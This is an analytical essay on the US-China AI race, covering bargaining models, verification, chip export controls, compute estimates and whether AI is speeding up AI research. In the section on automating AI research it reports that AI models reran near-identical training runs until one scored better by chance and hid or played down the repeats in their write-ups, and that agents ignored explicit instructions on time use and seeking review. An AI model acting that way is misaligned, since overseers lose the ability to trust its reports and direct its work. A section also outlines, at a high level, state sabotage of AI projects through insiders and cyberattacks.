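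Export controls on chips could affect both the size of the lead and the difficulty of verification. Ding writes in ChinAI that tighter controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety, especially if verification comes to rely on mechanisms built into the chips. He has also warned that controls may push China to develop its own advanced chips, over which the United States would have less influence. Marsh expects this shift to make verification harder.

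Ding accepts that the controls may be worth the lost cooperation, but he doesn't estimate how much would be lost. The example shows how the loss could be too large. If a leader has a p of 0.8 and a racing cost of 0.05, and its chip controls raise each side's cost of checking from 0.05 to 0.12, the controls eliminate every deal that both countries would have accepted, unless they also raise the cost of racing.

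### Promises from a country that is pulling ahead

A rival also has to consider whether the leader will keep the agreement once it is stronger. Suppose p is 0.6 and the two sides agree that the leader gets 0.6 and the rival gets 0.4. If the leader keeps advancing until p is 0.8, it can threaten to go back to racing. The rival could then expect only 0.05 from a race, so it might have to accept as little as that.

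A rival that foresees this will compare the 0.25 it can expect from racing now with a promise of 0.4 that may shrink to 0.05. It may well race or attack while it still has a reasonable chance. Fearon called this a commitment problem. Both sides would be better off if the leader kept to the original division, but nothing stops the leader from demanding more later.

The problem is worse the faster the follower expects to fall behind. Chinese officials can also read Anthropic's plan for a lead of one to two years. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, in reaction to its Mythos Preview model, that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". An official who shares this view might want to negotiate quickly, before China's position gets worse, or might decide that no American promise would be worth having.

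Aschenbrenner's plan has the same problem, because by the time the United States promised China non-interference, China would have no way to enforce the promise.

An agreement that limits both countries' AI development avoids much of this problem, because it keeps the leader from pulling further ahead. If p stays at 0.6, the original division remains acceptable to both. But each side must be able to check that the other isn't advancing in secret. Marsh would therefore start soon with a modest deal that doesn't yet limit either country, in which the two share information about their AI progress and verify what happens in each other's large data centres.

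### Sabotage as a follower's bargaining power

A country that is behind in AI may have other ways to put pressure on the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI and will sabotage a rival that seems about to gain a decisive advantage. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War.

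Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. It may be able to dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. They think the rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project and could do so fairly easily. The rivals could start by spying, then use hackers or blackmailed insiders to spoil a training run. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and still leave it open to hackers and insiders.

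If a rival would sabotage a leader that got too far ahead, a lead is useful only up to that point. The threat of sabotage would also give the follower leverage to demand inspections. In the bargaining model, the threat lowers the leader's chance of winning, p, and raises the cost of racing for both sides. Suppose p falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and each side's cost rises from 0.15 to 0.25. The leader's share in a possible deal then shifts from between 0.65 and 0.95 to between 0.35 and 0.85. The follower can hope for much better terms than its AI systems alone would get it, and there are more deals that both sides prefer to racing.

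But a country can deter its rival only if the rival knows what would provoke an attack. Dangerous AI progress is harder to recognise than a nuclear launch because AI systems improve gradually and companies keep some of the strongest to themselves. A government might strike too late, or mistake a data centre that serves ordinary customers for a dangerous project. To address this, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to use inspections to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones.

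Sabotage may also fail to stop the leader's project for long. The leader could keep copies of its weights and research elsewhere, rebuild, and hide the next project better. Marsh rejects sabotage by the leader against a follower because it provides much less time than a deal and could plausibly lead to a third world war. A follower that attacked the leader would run a similar risk of war.

The historical cases make it plausible that a superpower would consider sabotaging another's AI project, but they don't show that it would go through with it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The paper's example of successful covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer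 worm that damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Strong security could make the standoff more dangerous. The measures that protect model weights from spies and insiders would also block the mildest forms of sabotage. A rival that could no longer secretly disrupt a training run would have to choose between accepting the leader's advance and attacking openly. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore favour formal understandings that neither side will fortify its large data centres against attack, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. A country that relied on its lead for safety would find this hard to accept, because it would have to leave the systems that gave it that lead open to attack.

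### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The American president Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. Before the summits, on 13 September, Trump said that he worried about giving up America's edge over China and that winning would help address the risks of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

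Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. In his opening remarks, he said that AI development should always remain under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, lists both agreements in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

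Some people compared the U.S.-China AI safety channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that bold joint action was very difficult because both valued AI for global competition.

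Trump ruled out closer cooperation the day after Xi's visit ended, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). By 2 October he had also announced a voluntary AI accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

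These remarks fit Marsh's concern that a country sure of its lead will see less need for an agreement. They count somewhat against Anthropic's view but don't refute it, because the lead of one to two years that Anthropic has in mind does not yet exist. The lead also may not have been Trump's main reason, since he compared fears of an AI disaster to hoaxes in the same conversation with reporters. In the model, a leader that sees no danger in racing has little reason to make concessions even if its lead is short.

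In late October, the US and China were still discussing whether AI cooperation could be one of the results of their next summit, in Shenzhen, China, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). At the summit, on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese state account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. But Trump also rejected international AI rules that day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

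It is not clear how much Trump and Xi settled. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish basic safeguards, which the Chinese account does not mention. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

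None of the reported agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. A dialogue and an emergency channel require little of either side, so both can accept them and keep racing, whatever the size of the lead. Xi's statements are also weak evidence of what China would give up for a stricter deal, because they were general and a follower has an interest in any coordination that slows the leader.

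The United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, BigGo Finance reported. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved. The two leaders still met and discussed AI safety. But Ding expects chip controls to damage cooperation that includes checks built into the chips themselves, and the reported agreements contain nothing that demanding.

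## What the United States' lead over China consists of and how large it is

The chip controls still in dispute at Shenzhen protect only the compute part of the American lead. The other parts are algorithms (the methods for building and training models), talent, and deployment (the use of AI by businesses, governments and customers abroad). China may already be ahead in some of these. The four parts also change at very different speeds, since a rival can learn a new training method from one conversation but needs many years to build a chip industry.

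### Chips and electricity

Compute is the easiest part of the lead to measure, because analysts can estimate how many chips a company makes and look up how fast each one is. Anthropic's 2026 policy paper cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chris McGuire gives the same figures in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written in December 2025 for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

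McGuire took both companies' published plans and multiplied the number of chips by their processing power. The 4% and 2% come from a deliberately generous case in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In McGuire's middle case, Huawei makes half as many, and its share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. The share falls even though Huawei doubles its output, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and McGuire expected it to be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027.

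Epoch AI, a research organisation, has since made an estimate close to McGuire's generous case. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, while Nvidia's would have that of 23 million. Huawei's total would therefore be just under 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the edges of Epoch AI's uncertainty.

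Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and will get 9 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore produce roughly 1% as much computing power as Nvidia if it used only Chinese memory. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers provide, it would reach only 11%. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

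A spokesperson for Nvidia, which would like to sell more in China, told The Wire China that leading Chinese models that run well on Chinese hardware prove the country can build competitive systems at scale. That may be true of individual systems, but it doesn't contradict the estimates of total output.

However, comparing Huawei with Nvidia exaggerates the gap between the two countries, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia's chips. The market researcher IDC estimates that Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, and Huawei about 812,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. The AI Futures Project estimates that China has about 15% of the world's AI compute. Countries other than China and the United States have another 10%, which leaves 75% for the United States, five times China's share. The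 project expects these shares to hold through 2027.

Anthropic also cites "one study" that forecasts that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. This is the projected effect of a policy, not the present advantage. It falls between the fivefold gap in national totals and the 26-fold gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's output, as one would expect if tighter rules took away some of the American chips that Chinese companies now use.

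Compute also needs electricity, and China is well ahead in supplying it. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Anthropic's head of national security reported that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). China therefore has enough electricity to run less efficient chips, but spare electricity is of little use to a company that can't get enough chips of any kind.

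### Chip export rules in late 2026

Washington can change China's access to American chips within weeks, while China's own chip production will take years to change. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a much stronger chip than any it had previously been allowed to export there. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the US government was to receive 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licence applications case by case. One condition in the Federal Register limits a company's shipments of a product to China to half of what it ships to American users.

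In July 2026 a Commerce Department official still described exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as trivial (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and in November said it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, according to a Reuters report, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026).

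These sales probably did little to narrow the gap. McGuire had calculated that three million H200s would give China an amount of computing power in 2026 that its own annual production would not match until 2028 or 2029. If each chip cost $25,000, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000, about 3% of the three million.

Chinese companies also use American chips without owning them. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The rules did not forbid this because they covered chip sales but not remote access. A new rule closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant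 computing power to companies headquartered in China.

The threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to about 760 H200s, far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there pass chips on to China. American companies are exempt from this requirement.

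Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, cited in City Journal, attribute 10% of China's training capacity in 2024 to smuggling, and possibly as much as 40%. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. One such chip, the H100, draws about 0.7 kilowatts, and perhaps twice that with its server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly a million of them. If that estimate is right, smuggled chips give China more computing power than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

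Part of the evidence is that servers entering China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and Nanos and colleagues say only AI servers cost that much. China also records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. This is weaker evidence because it has an innocent explanation, which is that China records the country where a server was made, while Taiwan records the first country it is shipped to.

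The November rule already seems to be having an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. If Chinese companies lose access to those data centres in early 2027, the American compute advantage could grow considerably before either country builds another chip factory.

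### What a compute advantage is worth in months

A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current training runs once its own compute has grown fivefold. McGuire reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, fivefold growth takes about 13 months.

Better methods let the follower catch up sooner, because it needs less compute for the same result. Each year from 2012 to 2023, they tripled what a given amount of compute could do. If that continues, the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of 12.6 each year, and the follower catches up in under eight months.

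| Comparison | American advantage | Lead if only compute grows | Lead if methods improve too |
|---|---|---|---|
| National totals (AI Futures Project) | 5 times | 13 months | 8 months |
| After tighter controls (study cited by Anthropic) | 11 times | 20 months | 11 months |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 26 times | 27 months | 15 months |

The calculation assumes that both countries know the same methods today and put the same share of their compute into their largest project. The last row also assumes that China has no foreign chips. Still, the results are close to estimates that forecasters have reached in other ways. The AI Futures Project estimates the current lead at four to eight months, and the calculation gives about eight months for a fivefold advantage. The project also thinks China would need a year to catch up if the United States halted, which is close to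 the 13 months in the table. This agreement makes sense if a follower improves its methods more slowly when it has nobody to copy.

Anthropic's goal of a 12- to 24-month lead looks ambitious by this measure. Even an elevenfold advantage would give a lead of just under a year if Chinese methods kept improving at the usual rate. Anthropic expects tighter controls to produce a longer lead because it also wants to stop distillation and thinks companies with more compute can run more experiments and so find better methods.

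### Algorithms and the quality of models

Analysts cannot observe a company's methods directly, so they judge them by the models it releases. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, although the United States would keep its advantage in compute. If they did, they have since fallen behind again. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind. Chan used the same words in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, so the two count as one estimate. Anthropic's estimate of "at least several months" is equally vague.

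Estimates of the lag differ partly because people measure different things. Suppose the best American model scored 60 on a test in January and the best one in August scores 70, while the best Chinese model reaches 60 in August. An analyst who compares dates will report a lag of seven months, while one who compares scores will report a gap of 10 points, which sounds small or large depending on the test. If the test is so easy that both models score above 95, the gap in scores almost disappears, even though China is just as far behind.

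Neither figure measures how long the United States could pause, because the Chinese developer might need more than seven months to get from 60 to 70 without American models to learn from.

The measured lead also depends on the test. Developers can train their models for well-known public tests, so a follower may look closer to the leader on those than on new problems.

McGuire doubts that the United States has any advantage in algorithms. He thinks China equals or surpasses it in data, research talent, new methods and everything else that goes into AI except computing power. The lags in the table above, measured in months, are consistent with this, since a shortage of computing power alone could account for all of China's present lag. But China may also be worse at finding new methods and make up for it by copying, which would fit the same figures.

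An algorithmic lead can change faster than any other kind. A company that discovers a much better way to train models may pull months ahead with its next release, then lose that advantage as soon as its rivals learn the method.

### Researchers

No one has a good count of the people who can advance frontier AI, so analysts use rough substitutes such as the number of science and engineering graduates. Chhabra told senators that China produces far more such graduates than the United States. The United States attracts more talent from abroad, including many Chinese researchers, but relying on them makes it more vulnerable if people stop coming. Anthropic describes the researchers at Chinese labs as world-class.

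These judgements suggest that talent adds little to the American lead, but graduate numbers provide almost no information about the few thousand people who matter most at frontier companies. A country can lose its existing researchers to stricter visa rules or better offers elsewhere much faster than it can train a new generation, which takes many years.

Human talent may also matter less as AI systems take over research. The size of a country's research workforce would then depend increasingly on its compute, which limits how many copies of its best model it can run. This shift would favor the United States, which has more chips, over China, which has more engineers. People would still have to choose which questions to study and decide whether to trust the answers, and these judgments are particularly important in alignment research.

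### Ding's case for deployment

Analysts measure deployment by how many businesses and public bodies use AI, what they use it for, and whose systems foreign customers buy. In ChinAI, Ding argues that how widely a country adopts a technology determines its national power, and that adoption takes decades. Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* found similarly long delays across more than ten general-purpose technologies, those that many industries can use, such as electricity. Armies took decades to electrify, and gained most from better communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons.

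The American lead may be larger in adoption than in models. Ding reports that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing, which many of them would need in order to use AI, at half the American rate. Anthropic fears that China could instead put slightly weaker models to use faster and more effectively than the United States, and points to Beijing's national programme for spreading AI through the economy. Chhabra adds that China's manufacturing base is more than twice the size of America's, so China may be better placed to use AI in factories and arms production.

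If Ding is right, a lead of a few months in models has little effect on the balance of power. He also thinks the case for chip controls gets weaker if AI takes a decade or more to have a major impact, because by then China may have built an advanced chip industry of its own.

Anthropic replies that AI will spread much faster than earlier technologies. It writes in its paper that a government could put a new capability in hacking or autonomous targeting to use "in weeks, not years". Ding notes that the paper's source for this is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, and that there is a lot of evidence that people have exaggerated AI's role in drones. Still, some uses of AI have spread very quickly, such as the Firefox developers' use of Mythos Preview to fix security bugs.

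Ding allows that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development, but he expects the need for organisations to adapt to hold it back. His example is an OpenAI team of three engineers that built software without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written work, and they had to redefine their jobs around directing and checking AI agents. A whole economy or army would have to make a similar adjustment.

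The two sides are partly talking about different things. A small group of experts can start using a hacking tool in a week, while a hospital system or a supply chain may take many years to reorganise around AI. The difference matters for safety because some of the worst dangers don't depend on wide adoption. An intelligence explosion could happen inside one or two companies that are already the most eager users of their own systems. Ding's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that a short lead brings lasting national power, but much less reason to think there will be decades to prepare for a loss of control.

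### Five races and the value of resilience

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), an essay for RAND, builds on work by Jackson's colleagues that divides the AI competition into five races. In four of them, countries compete to develop the most advanced AI, use it across their economies, supply it to the rest of the world, and gain military and intelligence advantages from it. The fifth, which everyone should avoid, is a race to the bottom in safety that ends in a large-scale disaster.

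Jackson argues that the first country to develop very advanced AI gains only a head start. The technology's benefits arrive over many years, and so does the harm from accidents, misuse and lost jobs. A more resilient country, meaning one better able to prevent such harm and recover from it, could start later and still gain more overall.

Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower than the winner's. If AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs the winner 98, the winner gains 2 a year. The runner-up's costs are 93.1, so it gains 6.9 a year. If the runner-up starts a year late, its total gain overtakes the winner's about 17 months after the winner started.

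But this result holds only if AI does almost as much harm as good. If the harm to the winner is instead 50 a year, the winner's net gain is 50 a year and the runner-up's is 52.5, and the runner-up needs 21 years to overtake. Resilience matters more than speed only if AI does a great deal of harm. If that harm includes an irreversible loss of control, there may be no country left to recover.

Some evidence suggests that companies are already adopting AI faster than they learn to manage it. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that use AI, in which nearly a quarter made at least moderate use of AI agents but only one in five had mature arrangements for governing them. A country can work on resilience whether it is ahead or behind, so this work doesn't use up any of the months of lead that the other safeguards must share.

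### How each advantage supports the safeguards

A compute lead can support a longer pause than an algorithmic lead of the same size. If a leader has a threefold advantage in training models because it has three times the chips, its rival needs five to nine months to catch up at the growth rates used above. A single leak could end the same advantage in a day if it came from better methods. A leader that stops developing new models also keeps its chips and can use them for alignment research, while its methods only get easier for others to match.

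The United States can also trade access to its compute for concessions. Trump allowed H200 sales to China shortly after a summit with Xi, which suggests both governments treated chip access as part of a wider negotiation. But every chip the United States sells this way shortens its lead, leaving less time for safety work.

A deployment lead can provide leverage with less sacrifice, because countries and companies that rely on American AI have reason to accept American conditions. But it doesn't slow a rival's research, so it provides no extra time for alignment work.

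| Part of the lead | Time for alignment work | Support for a pause | Security | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Strong: chips run the experiments and the AI researchers | Strongest: a rival needs months or years to match it | Helps the leader recover, because a thief who copies the weights still lacks the chips | Strong, but selling chips shortens the lead |
| Algorithms | Moderate, while the methods stay secret | Weak: a leak or a rediscovery can end it | Depends on it most | Weak: proving the advantage may give it away |
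| Talent | Strong if researchers move to safety work | Indirect | Departing staff can take ideas with them | Weak |
| Deployment | None, and customers compete for the same chips | None: rivals keep their speed | Gives rivals more chances to distil the leader's models | Strong where others depend on American AI |

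## How racing shortens a lead and what can lengthen it

A leader can lose half its lead in a day without any change in what either side's models can do, so comparing the models would not reveal the loss. In the earlier example, the leader is at 12 units of capability and the follower is at 6. If the follower doubles its speed from 1 unit a month to 2, perhaps by opening a large new data centre, the lead falls from six months to three.

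Matching the follower's new speed does not restore the leader's lead. If both gain 2 units a month, the gap stays at 6 units and the lead at three months. To be six months ahead again, the leader needs a gap of 12 units, which would take half a year to build if it moved at 3 units a month while the follower stayed at 2.

### How a leader's success speeds up its rivals

*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that racing ahead in AI often speeds up competitors instead of leaving them behind. Its main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that this would help, but nobody knew how well it would work at scale. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors could tell from the release alone that the approach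 was worth pursuing. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

Knowledge then flowed back to the United States. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. DeepSeek had itself based smaller versions of R1 on Llama, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Google fared even worse after it published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI, then a small lab, used the design to overtake Google.

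The timing of R1 suggests that secrecy does little to protect a method once a product has shown that it works, though DeepSeek might have built a reasoning model soon even without o1. Releasing a model early also gives rivals more time to learn from its answers, including by distillation.

A leader's success can attract money and government support to its rivals as well. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each country's spending on AI looks like a threat to the other and gives it a reason to spend more. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". This mechanism is plausible, but Arbel and Tokson don't estimate how much Chinese investment has risen in response to American progress.

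Arbel and Tokson also point to leads that have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. AI methods spread much more easily, and they think o1 weakened the American position by showing Chinese labs a way to compete on methods instead of chips.

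### What a leader gains by going faster

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for the monthly progress of a follower that learns from the leader. The follower gains a + δG, where a is the progress from its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by picking up the leader's ideas.

Suppose the follower is 6 units behind and gains 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from the leader's ideas. The borrowed gain is equal to about 13% of the gap each month. If the leader pulls away until the gap is 12 units, the follower borrows 1.6 units a month at the same rate, and its total speed rises from 1 unit a month to 1.8.

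If the leader holds a steady speed, the gap eventually settles at the size where the follower moves just as fast. With these numbers, Gan's formulas give the following results:

| Leader's speed | Gap settles at | Lead while both keep moving | Time to catch up if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units a month | 2.25 units | 4.5 months | 6.9 months |
| 1 unit a month | 6 units | 6 months | 12.1 months |
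| 2 units a month | 13.5 units | 6.8 months | 17.3 months |
| 4 units a month | 28.5 units | 7.1 months | 22.5 months |

A leader that doubles its speed from 1 unit to 2 more than doubles the gap but adds only about three weeks to its lead. However fast the leader goes, its lead never exceeds 7.5 months. Doubling its speed does let the leader pause for five months longer, because a follower that depends on the leader's ideas slows down when the leader stops producing them.

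Even this gain disappears if the sprint provokes the follower into doubling its own research. The gap then settles at 12 units, and the leader again has a six-month lead and could pause for twelve months, with both sides moving twice as fast as before.

A leader also loses less of its lead by slowing down if its follower depends on it. When the leader halves its speed to 0.5, such a follower slows down too and never catches up, whereas one that gained 1 unit a month by itself would erase the lead within a year. But slowing down uses up some of the leader's room to pause later, because it can then stop for only about seven months.

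The results depend heavily on how much the follower borrows, which nobody has measured. Gan infers a borrowed share of about 80% from the AI Futures Project's judgement that China is roughly six months behind but would need a year to catch up if the leader halted. The same reasoning gives 94% if China is four months behind and 58% if it is eight months behind. In Gan's full model, halving the rate at which ideas spread lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

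### AI systems that speed up the leader's research

A leader can also lengthen its lead if its advantages speed up its research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula by Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, a developer with five times the compute and the same labour makes progress about twice as fast. If AI systems do all the labour and the extra compute also lets the developer run five times as many of them, it makes progress five times as fast.

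METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best outside evidence on whether AI is already having this effect. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on models, computing and staffing. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

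The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI probably accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

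Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that even a description of its research could shorten its lead.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for overall progress to have doubled in speed, researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment. Better methods are only one source of progress, so they must be arriving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods depend equally on labour and on compute for experiments, labour must be four to nine times as productive, because quadrupling one of the two only doubles the result. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that labour is now around ten times as productive.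 Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

Tadepalli objects that Anthropic would have had strong reason to expand its research compute as its researchers became more productive. Counting that expansion brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If Tadepalli is right, a rival with equally good AI researchers would still need many more chips to match Anthropic's pace.

METR's finding doesn't show that Anthropic's lead is growing, because METR studied only one company. If the leader in the example doubled its speed to 2 units a month and the follower stayed at 1, the gap would reach 12 units after six months and the lead would grow to a year. If the follower doubled its speed too, the lead would shrink to three months. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, but METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too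 low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to tests. Neither explanation implies that rivals are falling behind.

### AI systems still struggle to invent methods

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports much weaker results from Epoch AI's test of whether AI can do a whole research project by itself. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models had seen this method.

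OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for its slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and hid or played down the repeats in their write-ups. In a Princeton-led study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents ignored explicit instructions about how to spend their time and when to seek reviews.

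These results are compatible with METR's, because AI systems can make researchers much faster by writing code and running experiments while people still supply most of the ideas. Relying on people for ideas would limit how large a lead can grow, because people carry ideas from one company to another. But Epoch AI also found that newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still did not fully match it. A follower that reads about a new method may therefore still need skilled people to make it work.

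### Whether an intelligence explosion widens a lead

Some people who want one country to dominate AI expect its lead to become permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises their argument that once AI systems do the research, the pace of progress depends only on the best systems, so any capability gap can only grow at an increasing rate. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the final limits. They think competitors would soon catch up once their own systems started to improve themselves.

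Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents arrived, though that figure has been rising. They published the paper in September 2026, before METR reported its findings.

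If such an explosion does happen, the capability gap can grow enormously while the lead in months stays the same. In Gan's 18-month scenario, with the capability scale running from 0 to 100, the leader needs 15 months for the first half and three for the second. Suppose a follower takes exactly the same path six months later:

| Months since the leader reached 0 | Leader | Follower | Capability gap |
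|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5.8 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 29.4 | 9.9 | 19.5 |
| 18 | 100 | 29.4 | 70.6 |

The gap in capability grows twelvefold, but the follower stays six months behind. To lengthen its lead in time, the leader has to improve faster than the follower will when it reaches the same level, for example because the leader has more chips or has kept its methods secret. If returns diminish and progress levels off for both near some limit, the same six months will eventually separate two systems that are almost equally capable.

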